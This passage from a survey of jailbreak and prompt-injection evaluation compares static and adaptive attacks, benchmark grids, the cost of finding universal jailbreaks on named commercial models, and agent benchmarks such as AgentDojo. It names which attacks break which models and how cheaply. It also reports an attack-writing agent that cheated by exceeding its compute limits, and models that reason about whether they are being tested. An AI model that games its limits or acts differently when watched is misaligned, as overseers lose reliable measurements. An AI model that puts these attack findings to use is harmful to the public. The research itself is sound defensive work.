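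Surviving a long and varied search for attacks is better evidence of robustness than surviving a fixed list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checks each response before the user sees it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This does not establish the bound that 15,000 independent random attacks would give (a success rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence), because an adaptive attacker's attempts depend on one another and another attacker might search differently. The result is still persuasive, partly because code can check for a known secret much more reliably than for harmful advice.

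Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust. At best, evaluators try as hard as they can to break it and fail. To judge how much a failed attack means, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker made, what the attacker knew about the defence, and how well the same attack worked on the model without the defence.

### Repeatable tests and strong attackers

Static sets are still useful. A developer can run the same list on every new version of a model, as a regression test, to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness. The bookshop should keep testing the librarian story even after blocking it. A static set also represents attackers who copy prompts from the internet and give up when they fail. Nasr's team accepts that detectors can be useful against such attackers. If a defence already fails a static test, testers do not need to run a resource-intensive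 adaptive search.

Static tests are also much easier to repeat. Three of the studies tested PIGuard against prompt injections in AgentDojo tasks or tasks derived from them.

| Study | Target model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Four models, including GPT-5 Mini | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1–6% | 22.5–50% |
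| He, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2–3% | 10–35% |

The static results agree to within a few points, and all of them make PIGuard look safe. The adaptive results range from 10% to 71%. The studies used different target models and cases, but the attackers also differed in skill, knowledge and number of attempts. Even on the same 40 cases with Qwen, the ASR ranged from 22.5% to 50% depending on the search program. The adaptive tests were less reliable than the static ones, though more valid as measures of security.

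Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat, according to Rando and colleagues, because companies often update closed models without announcing it, so a second team may be attacking a different system. Human attackers make repetition even harder, because they learn and no two groups have the same skills.

One response is to standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. Ma and colleagues object that attacks made with human help are neither reproducible nor scalable, so their benchmark, AutoDojo, has a language model revise an injection over a small, fixed number of rounds, telling it only how often each version worked. Every defence therefore faces the same search procedure but different attacks. Of five defences that had almost completely stopped the static attack on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, also held up against the search. AutoDojo deliberately limits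 the attacker by not telling it which defence it faces and by requiring each injection to work across several users' requests. Its 28% success rate against PIGuard is therefore a standardised lower bound, and a stronger attacker might do much better. Developers could also design defences to beat this particular search.

Evaluators can also report results for several levels of attack on the same requests. *SecOPD* (2026) does this on the SEP benchmark, using six families of fixed attacks, then attacks adjusted to the target's prompt format, and finally the trained attacker PISmith. The fixed attacks make defences easy to compare across papers, and PISmith gives a better idea of the risk.

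Competitions produce new attacks, but once the organisers publish those attacks they become another static set. He and Zharmagambetov plan to hold new rounds every quarter to keep their benchmark current. ASR might then change between rounds because the participants have changed rather than the models. Including an unchanged older model in every round would help to separate these two effects, since any change in its score would have to come from the attackers or the tasks.

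## Running many attacks on many models

An attack that fails on one model may work on another, so testing one attack on one model gives little information about either. Evaluators would like to test every attack on every model, but this is expensive, and each new attack or model adds another set of tests.

### What a full grid costs

The work grows as a product:

total attempts = attacks × models × requests × attempts per request

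Judging then adds work for every response. Running 20 attacks on 30 bookshop assistants, with 100 questions per attack, produces 60,000 responses if each question is attempted once and 600,000 if each is attempted ten times.

A search program's attempts include every wording it tries. If GCG runs for 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidate wordings at each step, it makes 256,000 evaluations per request, or about 102 million for HarmBench's 400 text requests on a single model. A fixed template such as the librarian story needs only 400 responses. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in counts, because in each evaluation the model only scores a short target text and doesn't write a reply. But if one step takes as much computation as 92 short responses, as Beyer and colleagues estimated, the search still uses the equivalent of 46,000 short responses per request.

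Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes about 20 minutes per request against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, 400 requests take 133 GPU-hours. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports 1.8 hours per request for GCG with its default settings, or 720 GPU-hours for 400 requests. PAIR took 34 seconds and about three cents per request, though the target was Vicuna, which is easy to break.

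Running many attacks can take a lot of compute, even when each one takes little. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports a study of 70 jailbreaks on 14 models with 11,279 requests. It estimates that repeating the study would take about 107,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 12 years on a single GPU. Judging accounts for more than a quarter of that. The judge can cost far more than the target when the target is a cheap commercial model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the GPT-4o judge accounted for 95% of the total cost for models such as GPT-4o-mini.

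Evaluators save money in ways that weaken the attacks. Mazeika's team used an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, in place of the commercial models that some attacks use as helpers, and accepted that this might make those attacks less effective. Evaluators can also search for attack text once and reuse it. On Llama 2 70B, GCG had an ASR of 37.5% when it searched separately for each request, but 22.1% when the team reused text found by attacking four other models. Testing only with the reused text would have made Llama 2 70B look considerably safer.

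*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes supplementing the attack success rate with a metric that discounts each success by the effort spent on it. The discount was larger for PAIR than for GCG, probably because each PAIR round uses more resources. PAIR can still use fewer resources overall, since it needs far fewer rounds.

### AI agents that turn papers into code

Running many attacks also requires turning each published attack into a program that works with the benchmark's models and judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to do this. One agent reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes the program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The agents can also consult the attack's original code if it is public. They took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack,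 ranging from 3 to 96 minutes.

The team reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of them with the help of official code. For each attack, they chose one result from the paper and repeated it with the same target model, requests and judge where they could. The reproduced ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and 18 of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published result.

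The procedure favours high results. If a reproduction fell more than ten points short of the published figure, a more capable agent looked for errors and revised the program, and the team kept the revision if its ASR was at least as high. The team did not do the same for reproductions that scored too high, although four exceeded the published figure by more than ten points. For the six attacks with the largest initial gaps, the revisions reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. This would raise the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, enough to turn a small shortfall into the reported +0.26. Many of the corrections were probably real, but a fair check would also look for errors in reproductions that score too high.

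On five attacks, the mean ASR was 86.3% when the agents could read the official code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. The papers reported a mean of 77.0%. Fang and colleagues had chosen some of the five because their reproductions had beaten the published figures by the most, so the 86.3% is not typical. The comparison still suggests that papers often leave out details that an attack needs. For GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, access to the code raised the ASR by 48.6 percentage points.

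The choice of agent also mattered. When a different model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the plans, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46%. Because the plan caused the drop, the 46% result alone would make GTA seem a much weaker attack than it is.

A reproduced ASR can match the published one for the wrong reasons, so the team also compared four of the programs with the original code by hand and found no change to the core method. One of the four was ReNeLLM, whose ASR was 13.5 points above the published figure. Small differences in settings may explain that gap, since the new program used one fixed temperature, while the original picked one at random for each call.

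### Errors that a shared framework can fix

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a shared, human-written framework with 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. Its developers found errors in existing programs that were large enough to affect results. Some attacks search over tokens, but a user can send only text. When that text is converted back into tokens, neighbouring tokens may merge, so the target receives a different input from the one the search tested. Earlier programs checked only the attack text and missed merges where it meets the rest of the conversation. Correcting this and related faults raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the requests and attack unchanged.

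A second error arose when evaluators processed several prompts together to save time. With the standard software, Llama 3.1 8B's response to a prompt processed this way matched its response to the same prompt alone only 19% of the time, even with no randomness in its choice of words. The new software raised this to 71%. The framework also records the queries, time and computation used, and separates those used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. Best-of-N uses almost all of these resources to sample responses, while GCG uses almost all of them to search for a prompt.

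Shared code also means that everyone has the same bugs, and the errors of a shared judge affect every cell of the grid.

### Why a low average can hide a bad failure

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest mean ASR, at 9.13%. Half the attacks never succeeded on it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS-Attack 51.1%. An attacker who knows about Mousetrap can use it instead of the other 29, so the mean greatly understates the risk from that attacker.

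The mean attack success rate on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. The attack that reached 94% never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. By contrast, every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded at least half the time, so its average of 78.8% is a fair summary.

An average also depends on how many similar attacks the benchmark contains. Mazeika's team trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, and it had the third-lowest average ASR among the open models in HarmBench. Seven of the 16 text attacks in the results search for a string of tokens to add to the request, as GCG does. Their mean ASR on R2D2 was 2.7%, compared with 31.4% for the other nine, which include TAP at 60.8%. Adding more attacks like GCG would have made R2D2 look safer without any change to the model.

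In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a framework called Security Cube and use it to run 13 attacks on ten models. The table gives ASRs for four of the attacks on five of the models, including the most successful attack on each of these models.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-Max | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
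| ReNeLLM | 66.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 68.0% | 73.0% | 53.0% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 23.0% | 15.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 64.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41.6% | 35.1% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 23.6% |

Claude and Gemini have almost the same average attack success rate, but the best attack on Gemini hardly ever works on Claude. To fix these models, a developer would need to know each attack's success rate on each model.

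Security Cube also records the number of tokens each attack uses. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per request, 500 times as many as CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed template. LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97.0% of the time on that model and CodeAttacker 57.5%. But CodeAttacker did better on all four of the other models in the table, and over all ten models their average success rates were only about three points apart.

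The framework also covers five defences, each tested against all 13 attacks on two models. This adds 130 cells to the grid, and the averages hide failures here too. Hidden State Guard, which examines a model's internal activity for signs of an attack, reduced the success of most attacks by more than 95%. But it reduced the success of ActorBreaker, which spreads its request over several turns, by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other.

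### How many attacks are enough?

Suppose evaluators can run only some of Fang's 30 attacks and choose them at random. The earlier formula for saved responses also gives the chance that they choose an attack that exposes a serious weakness. For GPT-OSS-120B, five random attacks would include Mousetrap 17% of the time, and either Mousetrap or RTS-Attack 31% of the time. Ten attacks would include at least one of the two 56% of the time. Evaluators would need 21 attacks for a 90% chance of including at least one of the two, and 27 for a 90% chance of including Mousetrap.

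Even the full set of 30 attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Several are variants of one another, so the set covers fewer than 30 distinct ideas. The highest measured rate, however, tends to slightly overestimate that attack's true rate, because chance partly determines which attack comes first. Evaluators can correct for this by testing the top attack again on new requests.

Choosing attacks deliberately should work better than choosing at random, and Fang and colleagues recommend a small but diverse set. In the Security Cube results, running only the four attacks in the table would have given the same worst-case figures as running all thirteen, because the four include the most successful attack on each of the ten models. Running only ReNeLLM and ActorBreaker would have given an ASR of at least 68% on nine of the models, but only 27% on Gemini, where GPTFuzzer reached 64%.

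The right four are easy to pick after seeing the results. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three small open models in the study would have chosen LLM-Adaptive, which had the highest or joint-highest success rate on each of them, at least 91%. It never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini or Gemini. Some of those failures may be due to the attacker's limited access rather than the model's strength, because the attack works best with access to the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial services hide.

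Testing one attack from each family can also miss a much more effective attack in the same family. Fang's team grouped attacks by how they disguise a request. Attacks that encode or scramble it had a mean ASR of 26.0% on GPT-5.1, but this group includes the attack that reached 94%.

A practical compromise is to run a small set of attacks on every model and the full set on the models that matter most. The small set is a first screen for weak models, and evaluators should replace its attacks as they stop working on new models.

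### Attacks designed by AI agents

All these frameworks run attacks that people invented. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents write new attack programs, test them within a fixed computing budget and use the results to write the next version. The researchers compared these programs with 33 existing methods.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing method had an ASR of 47.5%, while programs from two separate runs of the agents reached 75% and 80%. These two figures are probably somewhat too high, because for each run the researchers reported the version, out of about 100, with the highest ASR on those 40 requests. Still, a gap of about 30 points in both runs is hard to explain by selection alone.

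The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Programs that the agents had developed for a different task on three unrelated models succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. This result is better evidence that the agents had found generally useful improvements, because they had never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

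The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and seldom had new ideas. They did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. They also cheated at times. After running out of real improvements, one agent exceeded the fixed limits and started each run from its previous best answer. Its score on the training case improved greatly, but its results on unseen cases did not. Anyone who uses agents as testers therefore needs test cases the agents can't see.

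The paper argues that developers should treat this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for a new defence. Adaptive testing would take less skilled labour, since the agents do work that people now do by hand for each defence. But these programs need access to the target's internals, so outsiders cannot run them directly on closed commercial models.

### Predicting rare failures from small tests

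A deployed model may answer billions of prompts, and no test is that large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to predict how the worst prompt in a much larger set will behave. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones follow a pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then approximately

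−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants. The researchers fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one bookshop question in 100 reveals an ending at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 1% of the time. Between these two points, −log Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the worst of 10,000 questions should reveal an ending about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%, compared with about 1% for the worst of 1,000.

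Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to compare two similar models, since with a forecast of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

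Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling responses. Outside evaluators usually have to estimate probabilities by sampling, which takes much more computation. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's success rate would exceed 50%.

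The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. It can estimate what happens when many more people try the same kinds of attack, but not what happens when an attacker studies the model and adapts. For example, it could not have predicted how well Mousetrap works from any number of failed DeepInception prompts.

### What automation leaves out

The frameworks cover different kinds of attack. Jailbreak Foundry handles text attacks that need little or no access to the target's internals and leaves out white-box attacks such as GCG, which need full access. AdversariaLLM includes many white-box attacks but works mainly with open models, and it doesn't yet support defences added around a model. HarmBench has 110 requests that come with images, while Jailbreak Foundry has none. None of these frameworks tests prompt injection against agents, where each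 attempt requires running a whole task with its tools. A model's rank in one of these frameworks therefore applies only to the kinds of jailbreak that framework tests.

Fang's team also considered only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. This made the reproductions easier to check but excluded attacks built for other purposes. An attack that doesn't fit the framework's standard interface still needs an engineer.

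Grids go out of date as well. TAP succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o when Fang's team reproduced it, but never on GPT-5.1. Newer attacks still broke GPT-5.1 easily, so a benchmark made up of attacks like TAP would overstate progress. Some of the progress would be real, but developers have also had time to train against well-known attacks.

Evaluators also cannot assume that newer models are safer. In Xu and colleagues' results, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, had an average ASR of 61.8%, almost the same as the 61.9% for Mistral 7B from 2023. The sharp improvement they describe in recent models is based largely on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

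Keeping a grid current means running every new attack on the old models and every old attack on the new ones. Each addition also changes the averages, so a model's score can rise or fall even though the model has not changed. Fang and colleagues propose numbered releases of the benchmark, with regression tests that keep results comparable across releases.

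## Whether the tests resemble attacks on deployed systems

For most cells in these grids, an evaluator sends a prompt to a model and a judge reads the reply. A bookshop customer deals with more than a model. One filter may check the question before the model receives it, and another may check the answer before the customer sees it. Staff may monitor conversations and ban people who keep trying to extract endings. Engineers call these protections safeguards. The assistant may also look up orders, issue refunds and carry on a conversation for fifty messages.

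Each of these differences tends to push the attack success rate (ASR) of the usual test in one direction.

| What the usual test leaves out | Likely effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Too high, because filters would block some of the successes |
| Account bans and monitoring | Too high, especially for attacks that need many attempts |
| Long conversations | Often too low, because attackers can build up to a request |
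| Tools and private data | Too low, because a text-only test has no refunds to issue and no customer records to leak |

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a range of jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and passed each exchange through the classifier that Anthropic, their employer, uses as a filter around its models. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text the classifier will accept, got 92% to 100% of exchanges through. A test without the filter would therefore exaggerate the danger from most of these attacks, but would barely exaggerate the danger from the strongest one.

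The effect of longer conversations varies more. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports tests of 15 closed models against single-message and multi-turn attacks. The ASR was higher in the multi-turn tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%, up from 2.19%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%). It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR was almost 45 points lower with reasoning turned on. People who use a product built on that model may have no way of knowing which setting the company chose.

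A failed long attack can also reflect a weak attacker. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues used a specially trained model to attack three leading models in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second, and the rest drifted towards refusal. Models could become more likely to refuse as an attack continues, or the attacker could become less effective. It was trained on single messages, and in earlier 30-round runs it had strayed from its goal and begun thanking the target for its insights. With one conversation per goal and model, the pilot cannot separate these explanations.

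### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to attacking a deployed service. It tested four closed models through the paid interfaces that software developers use, so any filters the companies apply there were also tested. The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 designed by an experienced tester. The 360 harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

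| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each cost in the table is the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For cyber requests alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for Grok.

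A real attacker needs only one universal jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who picks candidates at random, tries each on 8 requests, and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% most of the time. The expected cost is then

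cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The redundancy factor raises the cost when the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because they then represent fewer separate weaknesses. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first check. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak and the redundancy factor is 2, finding a distinct universal jailbreak costs about 50 × 2 × $0.35 = $35.

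By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. These figures exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. The often-quoted claim that both models broke for under $300 holds for the simple average but not for Gemini under this more careful estimate. An attacker who skips the quick check would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Grok remains cheaper to break, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. The prices cover only the queries, not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be high because FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts.

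Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that no attack succeeded on at least 75% of requests in any field, so an attack that worked on half the requests would not have changed the result. FAR.AI gives a lower limit on cost of about $14,200 for these models. After 1,000 random candidates without a success, the true share of working candidates is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try more than 300.

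The limit is the same $14,200 wherever the random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the search, so it can't establish whether Claude is safer than GPT, or whether either resists biology requests better than Grok. It also doesn't cover attackers who search against the live target. FAR.AI left those attacks out because of their cost, including the Boundary Point attack that got past Anthropic's classifier on earlier Claude models.

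Compared with human labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, one that scored 75% would have worked on about 98% of requests. The miss rate probably varies, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. For Claude and GPT, the human check covered 200 responses from earlier versions and found no real successes, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

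FAR.AI describes the conditions as identical, although Claude and GPT used less reasoning than Grok and Gemini in the first round of screening. Using less reasoning should have made Claude and GPT easier to break, so it does not explain why they resisted the attacks. A gap of 63 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance. All four models now have successors, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from public competitions, covers some of them.

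Working time, like money, is a measure of an attacker's effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though every system tested eventually broke. Working time includes the skilled work that query prices leave out, but it depends on who does the work.

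Timm and colleagues also point out that an attacker who fails on one service can try another. A model's own score matters most to a company choosing one, but the risk to the public depends more on the least robust model that is capable enough to help the attacker.

### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company filters messages or bans accounts. An attacker then faces only the model itself, so testing it without those safeguards is realistic. These tests are also easier to repeat because the downloaded weights stay the same.

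*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. The most successful was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes.

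FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, so the company's hosted version did not stop them either. DeepSeek could add a filter there, but it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer open model from Moonshot, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. A benchmark of direct requests would have rated both models as almost perfectly safe.

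Bare-model tests are also useful for closed services if the developer tests the whole service too. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests to the bookshop's bare model but only 1% with the filter on, the filter is stopping nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A customer who finds a way around it will then find the model easy to attack.

### Agents that read hostile text

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the prompt-injection results above, simulates a model acting on someone's behalf, which a text-only test cannot do. According to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), each test case combines an environment that supplies tools and data such as emails or bank transactions, a user task that the user wants done, and an injection task that the attacker wants done. The attacker's text appears where outside material naturally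 would, such as in the body of an email.

The banking part has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, and pairing each user task with each injection task gives 144 cases. *SecOPD* uses a version with 949 cases in all. Because the cases reuse the same tasks, they provide less information than 949 unrelated ones would, as with the near-duplicates in AdvBench.

A short program checks the environment afterwards to see whether the attack worked, for example whether money has left the account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids the unreliability of language-model judges. The result depends only on what the agent does, so an agent that promises to send the money but never does counts as safe.

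As with jailbreaks, evaluators have to check for over-refusal. He, Wang and colleagues define benign utility as the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack as the share it completes while an injection is present. An agent can complete the user's task and also carry out the attack, for example by paying the user's bill and sending money to the attacker. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before it reads outside material. On a newer benchmark called AgentDyn, CaMeL had an ASR of zero, but both utility scores were also zero.

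Researchers have criticised AgentDojo's realism on several grounds. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. Even an agent that resists the attack cannot complete this task, so measured utility under attack is too low. A real attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would probably leave the amount due in place.

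A deeper problem is that the agent's next steps usually follow from the user's request alone, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds in its review of five benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Real users often ask for something like "deal with the points in Anna's email", where the agent must follow some instructions in the email and ignore others. A defence that ignores all of them would score very well on the older benchmarks but be useless for this task. AgentDyn leaves more room for such cases. Ma and colleagues sorted its 60 user tasks and found that only 18 specified everything the agent should do, while 12 left the choice of action open and 30 left details open.

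The survey also criticizes yes-or-no scoring. If an agent drafts the attacker's email but doesn't send it, a check for sent mail counts the attack as a complete failure, even though it would succeed if the user clicked "send" without reading the draft. The published ASRs are therefore good evidence about the actions the programs check for, but weaker evidence about the safety of an assistant with a real inbox.

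### Whether a successful answer would help anyone

Jailbreak benchmarks mostly count answers that look harmful. An attacker also needs them to be right. Researchers can test this without judging dangerous text by applying jailbreaks to questions with known answers and measuring how much accuracy falls. They call the loss a jailbreak tax:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

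*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks can reduce the accuracy of a model's answers by up to 91%. Attacks with high success rates did not reliably preserve accuracy, so ranking attacks by success rate could put one that produces useless answers first. More capable models did not lose less accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion a year later. They ran 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and weaker models often failed to decode it. Opus lost about 2% under the Boundary Point attack. Struppek and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability when jailbroken.

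The newer study probably describes current models better, since it used stronger models and attacks that experienced testers had devised against real safeguards. But answering a multiple-choice question is easier than guiding someone through a long project. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary trial on an agent task. The tax may therefore remain for long pieces of work even if it has nearly disappeared for short factual answers.

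Judges rarely check whether answers to the harmful requests themselves are accurate. Yan, Sun and colleagues, in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, warn that a jailbroken model may invent a plausible answer and that a judge model may accept it because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error. The deliberately faulty answers that Panfilov and colleagues found would have the same effect. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes giving the judge an outline of what a proper answer should cover. FAR.AI's leaderboard does something similar, but a jailbroken DeepSeek model supplied the outlines, so the judge could miss an error that several models share. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly assess accuracy or how much an answer would help an attacker.

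Even a correct answer may be hard to use. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose weighting each success accordingly:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries it out, given the response

Difficulty ratings stand in for that probability, which is not observed. A language model rates each request from 1 (very easy to carry out) to 5 (very difficult), considering the expertise, equipment, time and legality involved, and a higher rating stands for a lower probability. Human annotators checked a sample of the ratings.

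By this measure, benchmark requests are more difficult than the harmful requests people actually make. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, averaged 1.35 and 1.13, compared with 2.1 for both AdvBench and HarmBench and 1.6 for StrongREJECT. Models also refused difficult requests more reliably. In one test of an open model from OpenAI, the success rate for requests at the middle level of severity fell from 34.4% for the easiest to zero for the most difficult. A model could therefore score well on AdvBench and still help with many of the harmful requests that people commonly make.

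Multiplying severity by probability is sensible, but the results depend on the severity scale. A request with severity 5 and a 1% chance of being carried out scores 0.05, while one with severity 2 and a 50% chance scores 1, so the milder request looks 20 times worse. If severity were measured by the number of people hurt, and the severe event would hurt 10,000 times as many, the severe request would rank higher. Ordinary chat logs also contain few determined attackers, so they are a poor reason to drop rare and catastrophic requests from a benchmark, and a better reason to report easy and difficult requests separately.

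Industry is moving towards scoring jailbreaks on several criteria. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### What is known of real attacks

Public evidence about real misuse comes largely from individual cases. Timm and colleagues cite research on the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of AI, an Anthropic report on a cyber-espionage campaign, and press coverage of a bombing in Las Vegas and of a lawsuit about mass shootings. This evidence varies in strength, since a lawsuit contains allegations, not findings. None of the cases can be used to calculate an ASR, which would also require a count of failed attempts. They also do not show how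 often attackers need a jailbreak, because a model may answer a harmless-looking question that is part of a harmful plan.

The cases still differ from the usual test. Anthropic's title describes the espionage as "AI-orchestrated", which suggests an agent doing a long series of tasks. A benchmark that sends one openly criminal request and scores one reply would not measure how well a model resists being used this way.

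The attacks in the study by Zhu and colleagues may be the closest substitute for real ones, because most came from people who had tried to break deployed safeguards, some of them for a reward. Nineteen of the 28 attacks disguise their text with a code, which makes sense against a filter that reads every message but is less necessary against a model without one. Filters therefore affect which attacks are worth testing as well as how many succeed. However, these testers had permission and expert knowledge, and criminals may prefer something easier, such as the old DeepSeek jailbreak.

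Models may also distinguish tests from real use. The written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Pro, for example, includes discussion of whether the model might be in a test. A model that identifies a prompt as a test might refuse more often because its behavior is being checked, which would lower the ASR, or comply more often because nobody would be hurt, which would raise it. The stock phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench make the tests easier to recognize. Evaluators could look for an effect by rewriting the requests as ordinary messages and comparing the results, but the new wording might also change the results by hiding the criminal intent.

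## Whether different evaluators reach the same result

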